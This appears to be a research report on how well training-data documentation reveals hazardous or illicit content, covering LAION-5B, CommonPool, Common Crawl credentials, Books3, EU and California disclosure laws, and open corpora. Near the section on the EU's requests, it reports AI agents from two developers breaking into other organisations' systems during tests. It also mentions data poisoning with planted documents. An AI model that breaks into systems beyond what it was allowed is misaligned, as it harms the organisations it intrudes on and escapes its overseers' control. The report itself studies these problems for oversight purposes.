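Kandpal and colleagues found a matching pattern in the Common Pile, a corpus they had assembled for a different purpose. They trained identical models on it and on several other corpora. The Common Pile has a large proportion of scientific and scholarly text, and the model trained on it did best on MMLU and a set of science questions. On HellaSwag and two other tests of everyday common sense, it did much worse than the models trained on FineWeb, OSCAR or the Pile. Kandpal and colleagues note that the Common Pile has little text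 from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. Someone who knew only the sources could have predicted both results. Their larger models, with 7 billion parameters, were also strong at programming and weak on HellaSwag.

Researchers have turned such relationships into formulas. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes an "additive" law in which the mix sets a floor for the model's prediction error, and a larger model or more data brings the error closer to that floor. In the usual notation for such laws, this is roughly

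error = *E*(mix) + *A*/*P*ᵅ + *B*/*T*ᵝ,

where *P* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. *E* is the only part that depends on the mix. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why mixes behave predictably. They assume that all domains require some of the same basic skills and that each also requires specialised ones. Because a model has limited capacity, domains compete for it, so changing the share of one affects the model's error on the others. Their method predicted errors more accurately than earlier formulas did.

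The mix explains only part of a corpus's quality, even on broad tests. Wettig and colleagues copied the proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu classifier produced, but chose pages at random within each category. This recovered 84% of the classifier's average gain. The same method recovered only 35% of the gain from the classifier used with DCLM, so most of that gain came from which pages the classifier chose within each category. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixes came from relatively few small models and may not transfer to much larger ones.

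A developer who wants a model for teaching chemistry could therefore use the shares to choose between two corpora or decide what to add. But the formulas predict the average error over a whole domain, and a few hundred documents have almost no effect on that average. If one version of a corpus had 500 documents about an unusual poison and another had 500 ordinary chemistry papers instead, both could have the same published sources and shares, and the formulas would then predict the same error for both.

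## Did documentation point to the harmful material later found?

Between 2023 and 2025, outsiders found or traced harmful or illicit material in four widely used datasets that already had public descriptions. The table compares what the makers wrote with what the outsiders found, to test how much readers can learn about specific material from documentation.

| Dataset | What its makers wrote | What others found | Outcome |
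|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, 5.85 billion images with captions | It has sexually explicit and abusive content, but a filter removed illegal content | 3,226 suspected child sexual abuse images, 1,008 of them validated | General warning, silent on this material |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion images with captions | It is "highly likely" to have sensitive data | Passports and credit cards, at least 136,000 résumés, and at least 100 million images with unblurred faces | General warning |
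| Common Crawl, one crawl of 2.67 billion pages | Page counts and file formats | 11,908 working keys and passwords | Silent |
| Books3, a part of the Pile | It is a copy of the books on a private file-sharing site | Pirated books, traceable one by one | Named outright |

LAION-5B and CommonPool are collections of images, but they come from Common Crawl, as text corpora do. Both have a complete datasheet based on Gebru and colleagues' questions, which makes them a good test of datasheets.

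### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of image links with captions. In the accompanying paper, *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) were frank about much of the content. They wrote that the dataset was known to include sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, which they had kept for safety researchers. They tagged 3% of the images, about 175 million, as pornographic or sexualised so that users could exclude them, and warned that harmful images were likely to get past any automated filter.

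Schuhmann and colleagues were less careful about illegal content. In the main text, they state in one sentence that they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, to filter it out, and they give no error rate. The datasheet does not mention child abuse images. Its closest question to illegal material is about export controls and other regulatory restrictions, and they answered "No."

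David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse online, began to investigate in September 2023, after a tip from another researcher (Fortune, 2023). Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared the dataset with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, among other methods, and outside organisations verified new candidates. 404 Media reported the counts in the table, which are probably too low. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers went through about 32 million entries, roughly half a percent of the dataset, and called their total "a significant undercount".

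A careful reader might have suspected that the dataset contained some illegal images, because it was enormous and the authors admitted that filters fail. But that reader would have had to disregard the two statements that addressed the matter most directly, the sentence on filtering and the "No". I think the documentation gave a general warning that was accurate about explicit content but misleading about illegal images.

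LAION took the dataset offline and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes the work.

According to that paper, LAION worked with child-protection organisations to match the dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints of known illegal content, and removed 2,236 links, about one entry in 2.6 million. The unusual poison in the earlier Olmo 3 example, at 500 documents, would be about a third as common. Nobody keeps a list of fingerprints for pages about a poison, so the same method could not find them.

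The datasheet also said that nobody should use the dataset as it was to build production models. Yet the same paper cites Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, as evidence that the dataset is useful. Stability AI, one of the dataset's two sponsors, has disclosed that early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION data, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). The advice seems to have had little effect even on people close to the project.

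### Identity documents and faces in CommonPool

*DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool as a follow-up to LAION-5B with stricter safety measures. Its developers discarded every image or caption that their filters flagged as sexual or toxic, and their download software blurs the faces it detects.

One datasheet question covers sensitive data and lists examples, including health data and "forms of government identification". The developers answered yes and wrote that sensitive data was "highly likely" at that scale. Anyone who read both the question and the answer should have expected the dataset to contain some passports. That detail came from Gebru and colleagues' wording of the question, as the developers' answer would fit almost any web dataset.

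For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and text within the images, then checked the results by eye because many of the flags were wrong. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, including some children's documents.

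For résumés, they could estimate a total:

1. A keyword search found 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 images still downloaded.
2. The researchers kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake.
3. They matched 168 of these to real people with an online profile or press coverage.

Scaling this up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés in the whole dataset. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without the keywords and because some real people have no public profile. Some of the 168 résumés disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of children.

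The developers' description was more useful on faces because they had published an error rate. In their tests, the face detector had a recall of 90.53%, so it missed about 9.5% of faces. A reader who guessed that CommonPool had a billion faces would have expected about 95 million to remain unblurred. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. How closely these figures agree depends on the guess of a billion faces, but none of the other descriptions gave enough information for even a rough calculation.

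For sexual content, the datasheet says only that the filters "are not 100% accurate". *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) estimates that about 130 million entries in CommonPool, or 1%, come from websites that an outside service classes as unsafe for work. The label applies to whole sites, so some of the images may be harmless. But the datasheet's wording gave developers no indication of how many such entries to expect.

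As with LAION-5B, the developers meant the dataset for research and advised against using it in deployed products. They released the list of links under a licence that allows commercial use. Hong and colleagues report more than two million downloads but could not establish whether any popular commercial model had trained on the dataset.

### Working passwords in Common Crawl

Common Crawl's announcements and user guide describe an archive, and a reader would learn nothing from them about passwords.

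Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned the December 2024 crawl on behalf of Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials. The software looked for text in the format of a password or an access key, which lets one program use another company's service. It then tried each one and counted only those that worked. It found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. Website developers had often copied the same key to many pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

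Truffle Security has a commercial interest in showing that leaked credentials are common. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security news, repeated the finding and called it expected, but did not run its own scan. Anyone with enough servers could repeat the work, since the crawl and the scanner are public. The count would probably be lower now, because Truffle Security helped the affected companies revoke or replace several thousand keys.

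The title overstates what the study covered. Leon scanned Common Crawl's raw files and did not have access to the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Many of the keys were in web page forms and scripts, which text extraction usually discards. A finished text corpus would therefore contain fewer of them, though one that keeps program code might retain more.

A security specialist would have expected the keys anyway. Leon decided to look because the company had already found many secrets on the public web. General knowledge of what people put on websites was a better guide here than the documentation.

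### Why Books3 was different

Gao and colleagues wrote that Books3 was a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private site where members shared ebooks. A reader could have worked out from this that Books3 was probably mostly commercial books that the site's members had no right to distribute.

Journalists and authors were later able to trace individual works, partly because Books3 was a separate, named part of the Pile, so nobody had to pick the books out of billions of web pages. Its text was also available to download, and a book's text usually includes its title and author.

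In its description of the GPT-3 training data, OpenAI listed two collections of books but did not say where they came from. An author who read the description therefore could not tell whether the collections were lawful or whether their own books were included.

The Pile's web component probably includes some pirated text too, but no one could infer which books from the name "Common Crawl". The same applies to dangerous technical text. If a developer added a separate collection of old weapons-laboratory reports to a corpus and named it in the documentation, readers would know what to test the model for. If a retired chemist's page about an unusual poison came in through the crawl, the documentation would list only Common Crawl.

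### Is the sample biased?

All four datasets are open to anyone, and in each case people found the kind of material they were looking for, so these cases can't show how often documentation fails. Few newspapers would report a search that found no illegal images in a well-documented corpus. Private corpora could be cleaner, because large companies can pay for better filtering, or just as bad, because many of these corpora start from the same web pages.

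Fortune reports that Thiel's group used other datasets in its work but scanned only LAION's for its report, so other public datasets may contain similar images.

People also tend to find what they already have tools to detect. Child-protection organisations keep fingerprints of known images, software can test whether a password works, and a résumé usually has the word "résumé" or "CV" on it. A clear description of a dangerous procedure has no such marker. The four cases are therefore probably poor evidence of how much hazardous text these datasets contain, and the absence of a similar discovery about poisons or explosives is weak evidence that they contain none.

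Hindsight also makes it easier to read "sensitive data" as a warning about passports once someone has found them. In a fairer test, readers would write down what they expect to find before anyone searches the data, as in the experiment with two groups of engineers suggested earlier.

These objections limit what the cases show about documentation in general. But LAION-5B alone still shows that a dataset can contain illegal material that its datasheet does not mention, even when the datasheet answers every question.

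Such cases may also become rarer, because outsiders won't know where to look if a company doesn't name its datasets. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* contrasts Stability AI's openness about its early models with the model card for a 2024 successor, which mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The paper suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may explain the change. Hong and colleagues worried that their own audit could also discourage disclosure, although they point out that developers were already disclosing little.

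## What do developers of leading models now disclose?

Between 2020 and 2025, developers of leading models typically went from publishing a table of training data sources to publishing a sentence or two. Laws in the European Union and California now require public summaries of training data. These summaries are more informative, but neither law requires developers to say whether the data includes text that is dangerous but legal.

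### From a table to a sentence

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of training data and the share of each, but did not identify two collections of books. Meta's February 2023 paper on its LLaMA models also included a table of sources and shares. A month later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

By 2025, developers of leading models normally described their training data in a sentence or a short paragraph. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, reprints in full the passages on training data in the documentation of three leading models. OpenAI's passage on GPT-5 is a single 43-word sentence that mentions public information from the internet and information from partner companies, users, trainers and researchers. Mistral's paragraph on Mistral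 Large 3 adds that the company trained the model on what people typed into its products. Google's paragraph on Gemini 3 Pro lists the most kinds of data, including downloadable datasets, crawled pages, licensed data and synthetic data. None of the three passages names a dataset or gives the share of data from any source.

Statements this general would be true of almost any large model. Someone checking whether GPT-5's corpus covered an unusual poison would learn only that the corpus included web pages.

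For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers score developers on what they disclose, and in December 2025 they reached a similar conclusion. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that they found the composition of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly the data's characteristics and how developers acquire it.

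Orr thinks copyright lawsuits have given companies a reason to disclose little. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz also blame competition. Open Future suspects companies were waiting for someone else to publish first and did not want to admit that they all train on much the same public text.

### The European summary

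Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and open models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the mandatory form. The duty took effect in stages:

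- From 2 August 2025, it applied to newly released models.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office could enforce it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- By 2 August 2027, developers must also publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The Commission wanted to help copyright holders, people whose personal data companies may have used, and researchers studying "potential risks and harms", among others. Because it also wanted to protect trade secrets, it did not require companies to give the exact mix of sources on the form. GPT-3's table of shares therefore gave information that the law doesn't require.

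The table shows the main fields for a text model, and what an answer would reveal about hazardous or obscure content.

| Field | What the developer has to state | What a reader learns about text on an unusual poison |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Almost nothing |
| Types of content | A general description, such as "scientific text" or "source code" | Whether papers on chemistry are likely |
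| Latest date of collection | Month and year | Which discoveries are too recent |
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Possibly a lot, if the reader can search the dataset |
| Commercially licensed data | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images or something else | Nothing, because the publishers stay unnamed |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description | Little, unless a name gives the subject away |
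| Pages from the developer's own crawler | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of text | Which sites to look at, but not which pages |
| User data | Yes or no, and which products it came from | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, and which models generated it | Little, though the other model may have its own summary |
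| Other sources | A description in the developer's own words | Possibly a lot, if the developer scanned an unusual archive |
| Removal of illegal content | A general description of the measures | Nothing about legal text |

The upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit. C4, the Pile and the Olmo 3 mix would all fall into this band, although the Olmo 3 mix has 38 times as many tokens as C4.

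A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. For a developer whose public datasets were the same sizes as the parts of the Olmo 3 mix, the threshold would be about 178 billion tokens. The developer would have to name the Common Crawl text, the scientific PDFs and the code, but could describe the mathematics pages, the arXiv papers and Wikipedia in general terms. A few hundred million tokens of toxicology reports would be far below the threshold, although they would be more likely to contain the poison than most of the datasets above it.

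The list of domain names could be more informative, but it covers only pages that the developer's own crawlers fetched, or that somebody fetched on its behalf. The form counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there would not have to list any websites. For developers that do their own crawling, the list could be long. Wettig and colleagues found 14.7 million website names in their sample of Common Crawl, and a crawl of that breadth would require a list of about 1.5 million, a tenth of them. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

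The field on illegal content is the one most closely related to safety. The Commission gives child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted works as examples, and blocklists, keywords and classifiers as possible measures against them. Developers do not have to report how much a filter caught or how much remained, so Schuhmann and colleagues' one-sentence account of filtering LAION-5B would have been an acceptable answer.

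Most text about poisons is legal, because it appears in journals, textbooks and patents. A developer that had removed all of it could report this only in the optional comments. The same applies to filters for weapons knowledge, such as the biosecurity filter OpenAI mentions in its gpt-oss model card.

### How researchers graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries. The researchers divided the form into individual pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them, such as whether the developer gave a contact address and whether it led to a particular person or department. Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and the third at Mozilla, which supported the research.

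An evaluator scores each question 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* uses weights from 1 to 25, which the researchers chose by judgement. The questions count towards two grades. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

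In January 2026 the researchers could find only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%. When the Phi-4 document reached the question of whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data, the company answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

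The companies started to publish summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page that tracks them, listed 80 summaries on 2 December 2026, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but had none that the lab could find. The lab had graded 64 of the 80. In August it had found 39 summaries and counted 20 missing. The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one stayed at roughly two thirds, though the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

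| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (90–95%) | A+ (95% or more) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ (60–75%) | C (50–60%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ (60–75%) | D+ (40–50%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C (50–60%) | D+ (40–50%) |

Only 11 of the 64 graded summaries got B+ or better for usefulness, and most of those came from small or open developers. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+. Summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss were among those missing.

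The grades measure how well a summary follows the form and helps people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, rather than how much a reader can learn from it about hazards. Only 17 of the 242 questions are about the form's section on data processing, which covers both copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

The developer of the image generator Bria 3.2 trained it only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information, and the summary scored 94.7% for usefulness. That summary can satisfy copyright holders, because the owners agreed to the use, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about what was in the images.

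The researchers also assume that an answer is correct unless the summary contradicts it. They did not check answers against the data, and for most of these models they could not have. The scores are probably less certain than their decimal places suggest, because one person scored each summary and a second reviewed the result instead of scoring it independently.

### What the summaries leave out

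AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists the lab's complaints as of 7 August, including that most developers reported using Common Crawl without specifying which crawls. The form gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset, so it seems reasonable to expect developers to name each snapshot. Without the names, a reader who finds the retired chemist's page in one crawl cannot tell whether the developer used that crawl.

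The lab also found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not block them.

Some answers on illegal content were also vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures, which leaves unclear whether it used them for the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok described no relevant measures in that section, not even for child abuse material.

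Some summaries were hard to match to a model. Google published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often differed in important ways. OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the models' other documentation.

A further problem is that a company modifying somebody else's model has to describe only the data it added. For example, the Polish model Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so its summary need not describe the original pretraining corpus. If the original model came out before August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

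Bielik's developers give one unusually specific detail in an optional comments box. They mention using the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. Anyone can search these small encyclopedias to see what obscure content they might have contributed to the training data.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office began using its powers in August 2026, though sources disagree on the day. Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he probably saw the requests. Mondaq, a site for articles by law firms, gives 29 August, which is too late because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

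The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

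The next step seems to concern safety incidents rather than summaries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies because their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

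The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the summary form correctly, but under the Act it does not check whether the developer trained on specific content. Even a successful investigation of a summary would therefore not establish what a corpus contains.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics. According to Orr, these include the types of data, how the developer acquired them, any cleaning or filtering, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the law covers models released since 2022. The law exempts three groups, including models made only for national security and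 provided only to federal bodies.

A developer might mention a filter for dangerous knowledge when describing how it cleaned and filtered its data, but the law asks only for a high-level summary. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. An illustrator might learn which dataset to check, but not whether it contained a particular drawing. A reader asking whether the data included information about a particular poison would have the same problem.

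LawAI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries under the law. According to Orr, OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. These are nearly the same categories that OpenAI gave in its sentence about GPT-5.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes its claim that enforcement would "gut the AI industry". In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company says that the law "hands competitors a roadmap".

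On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that details about datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general. On free speech, the judge reasoned that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives the public information for choosing between models, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). California's attorney general repeated that argument on appeal, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

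The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

The court's reasoning depends on the summaries helping people choose between models. OpenAI's summary gives little help to someone choosing a model for a school or hospital, because a competitor could truthfully publish the same list of categories.

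### Reasons, trade secrets and security

Orr argues that more detailed lists would not solve the problem. Knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why the developer included it, and people need the reasons to challenge the decision. He writes that developers improvise as they build datasets, and that documentation then presents their choices as a tidy sequence with no apparent alternatives. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these find pages or which they visit first. Common Crawl's priorities are public partly because Baack interviewed its staff.

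Some fields in the European form cover developers' reasons, such as the purpose of a crawler, but Orr is right that most concern contents. Reasons would sometimes help a safety researcher. If a developer explained that it had added chemistry papers to raise a model's test scores, the researcher would know to test the model on chemistry. Reasons would not help with obscure text that arrived by accident, such as the retired chemist's page, because nobody decided to include it.

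Developers mainly reply that such details are trade secrets. This is most plausible for the data mix and the filters, because Wettig and colleagues raised a model's scores by changing the proportions of topics and formats. It is less plausible for the names of public sources. Open Future argues that proper summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because they would show nearly identical lists of websites. xAI has published European summaries for two Grok models while fighting the Californian law, and the lab graded both more useful than any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

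Estimating how much hazardous content remains in the training data requires information about the filters, which is among the information developers have the best reason to protect. But some of it would be of little use to a competitor. A developer could publish a safety filter's recall and an estimate of what it missed without revealing how to build a better model. O'Brien and colleagues released far more than that, although they had no product to sell.

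OpenAI also cited safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's dataset. Safety is a good reason not to publish a list of hazardous pages, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates and broad categories. Naming the subjects a filter covers might show an attacker which ones it doesn't cover, but anyone with access to the model can find that out by asking it questions.

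## What can fully open corpora document that others cannot?

Readers have to infer what a corpus contains from a public summary or a table of sources, but they can search the text itself if the developers publish it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked what 41 entries for language models disclosed about pretraining and classed 14 as open and reproducible. All 14 met the requirements for describing how the developers processed the data, letting others replicate it and publishing the training code. None of the other 27, whose developers released only the model's parameters, met the last two requirements.

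The open entries did worse at describing what was in the data. Only three of the 14 met the requirement for breaking the corpus down by domain, and none met the one for languages, though partial answers did not count. Still, a developer who publishes a corpus lets others measure it but may not have measured much of it first.

### What the makers of five corpora released

| Corpus | Text | Information about sources | Filters | Text that the filters removed |
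|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS | A large part, for people who accept an ethical charter | A catalogue, with origins for documents from the chosen sources | Code, with cutoffs for each language | Web pages are still in the dataset they came from |
| Dolma | All of it | The source of each part | Code and cutoffs | Web pages are still in Common Crawl |
| Common Pile | All of it, before and after filtering | Sources and licences | Code | Readers can compare the two versions |
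| Olmo 3 | The cleaned pool and the training mix | Sources, with topics and quality scores for web pages | Code and classifiers | Web pages are still in Common Crawl, but someone would have to collect the PDFs again |
| Apertus | Public datasets that readers download themselves | The version and licence of each dataset | Code | Readers can compare the result with the original datasets |

BigScience, a one-year project with more than a thousand participants, built ROOTS to train the multilingual model BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of the text, partly at hackathons where people added entries for their own languages to a shared catalogue. The other 38% came from the web dataset OSCAR. The team included it because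 they had too little text otherwise and wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which had relied heavily on Common Crawl.

Native speakers of 13 languages set the cutoffs for filtering the OSCAR pages. The filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. Contributors also wrote a list of flagged words for their own language. The team asked them to choose words typical of pornographic spam instead of general sexual vocabulary, which probably avoided some of the damage that C4's blocklist did. Laurençon and colleagues also report that, because of a bug, the only program code the pipeline kept was under GPL licences, a mistake that would not have shown up in a list of sources.

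Dolma is easier to obtain, because the Allen Institute for AI publicly released the whole corpus and its tools. The institute has since published improved versions, so a statement about Dolma's contents needs a version number. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the open licence on a collection such as Dolma does not cover the documents in it, whose authors keep their copyright.

The Common Pile's developers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices to find openly licensed web pages. A page may show such a notice only because it uses one openly licensed photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept those that openly licensed all their content. They also left out several existing datasets whose licence information they did not trust.

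An open licence does not show whether a text contains hazardous information. The Common Pile includes US patents and patent applications back to 1782, federal government documents, and books from before 1929, any of which could describe how to make an unusual poison. Readers can check whether they do, and can compare the two released versions to see which documents the filters and deduplication removed.

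The *Olmo 3* developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering by web address, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left a pool of 9.7 billion. The training mix contains at most 3.15 billion of them, so at least 6.5 billion cleaned documents are public but were not used in training. To find out whether the model was trained on a document in the pool, a reader therefore has to check the mix as well. The published mix is a reconstruction of what the developers sampled during training, but they state that it includes every token the model was trained on.

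The scientific PDFs in *Olmo 3* are harder to check. The institute collected 238 million with its own crawler and kept 108 million after filtering. Outsiders cannot study the other 130 million by rerunning the filters on Common Crawl.

Apertus, whose European summary got the best grades, takes all its training data from datasets that anyone can download. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) links to a public spreadsheet that gives the version and licence of each dataset. If a website owner blocks AI crawlers this year, the developers also drop that site's pages from older crawls. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, this removed more tokens in English than in other languages. Readers who search the original datasets without applying the same exclusions will find pages that Apertus was not trained on.

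Xu and colleagues also report that they could not tell which website's objections applied to images from some datasets, because those datasets keep only the address of the server that hosts each image. When downloading images, they used a safety filter to protect the computing centre's network. They warn that it was not a thorough scan for sexual or violent content, because readers could easily have assumed that it was.

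### Searching instead of inferring

A developer who wants to know whether an open corpus covers an unusual poison can search the text for its name and read the results. They can separate pages that explain how to make the poison from reviews of crime novels, count the pages with instructions, and see whether the training mix repeats them. If the corpus went through a safety filter, they can also check which of the pages it caught. Some developers provide tools for this. For example, the software released with *OLMo* (2024), a model trained on Dolma, shows what text the model was trained on at each step.

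Anyone searching a corpus must name what they are looking for, and specialists disagree about what counts as hazardous. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, calls the lack of a clear definition a major obstacle to good safeguards. It divides biology into content that models should refuse to give anyone, content for verified researchers, and content they should never refuse. A search report would need to specify which of these groups it counted, because almost all biology belongs to the last one.

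Paraphrase also makes relevant pages hard to find. A chemical can have a systematic name, several trade names and a nickname, and a page in another language may use none of them. A search by meaning would find more of these pages than a search for exact words, but would also return more irrelevant ones.

Removing repeated text can also make search counts misleading. Olmo 3's developers split their web pages into 57 parts and, within each part, removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy. If forty websites had copied the same long recipe for the poison, most of those pages could still be in the corpus without the recipe. A search for the poison's name would find all forty pages and overstate how often the recipe appeared in the training data.

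The size of a corpus limits who can search it. The Olmo 3 web pool contains 36.5 terabytes of text, so an index twice the size of the text, like Gu and colleagues', would take up about 73 terabytes. A company or a university could afford that, but a small firm building a product on the model might not. An open corpus helps such a firm mainly if somebody else searches it and publishes the results in a form the firm can use.

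### Proposals for better forms

In a review of existing research, Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, found that the common forms had no section on security. Appel proposes adding four questions to datasheets:

- Does the dataset's purpose make attacks on it more likely?
- Did the creators take measures against attacks when they processed the data?
- Is there a list of known attacks on the dataset?
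- Will there be security updates?

These questions are about attacks on the dataset, such as planting documents to change how a model behaves. They suit web corpora because anyone can publish a page, and 250 planted documents were enough to do this in Souly and colleagues' tests. But the makers of a corpus may not know the answers. Appel cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common kinds of attack, and accepts that people without the information may write false answers. Nobody has tested whether the questions improve security. The answers also would not cover hazardous text that people published for ordinary reasons, such as the chemist's page.

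Freeburg wants dataset cards to record the extraction program and the share of text windows with no heading or list symbols. That measure needs no human judgement, and Freeburg estimates that anyone could recompute it in an afternoon. The card would also give the share of documents long enough to fill a window.

Freeburg's tests also show how such a figure can mislead. The measure rated a copy of *Moby-Dick* as perfectly clean once its Markdown symbols were removed, although every chapter title was still on its own line. A second program, which searched for short standalone lines, found only 4 of the 141 titles. A count of zero can mean that the program fails to detect its target, which matters even more when the target is hazardous text.

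### A hazard section for datasheets

None of the standard forms has a question about what hazardous content a dataset contains. The table shows a draft section to cover this, with invented answers for a corpus of 10 billion documents.

| Field | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Category searched for | Instructions for making or spreading toxic chemicals, excluding news reports and safety advice. A link gives the full definition |
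| Categories not searched for | Explosives, biology, computer attacks |
| Method | A classifier scored each document in the sample, and chemists read everything above the cutoff |
| Sample | 1 million documents, drawn at random from the final training mix |
| Documents found | 0 |
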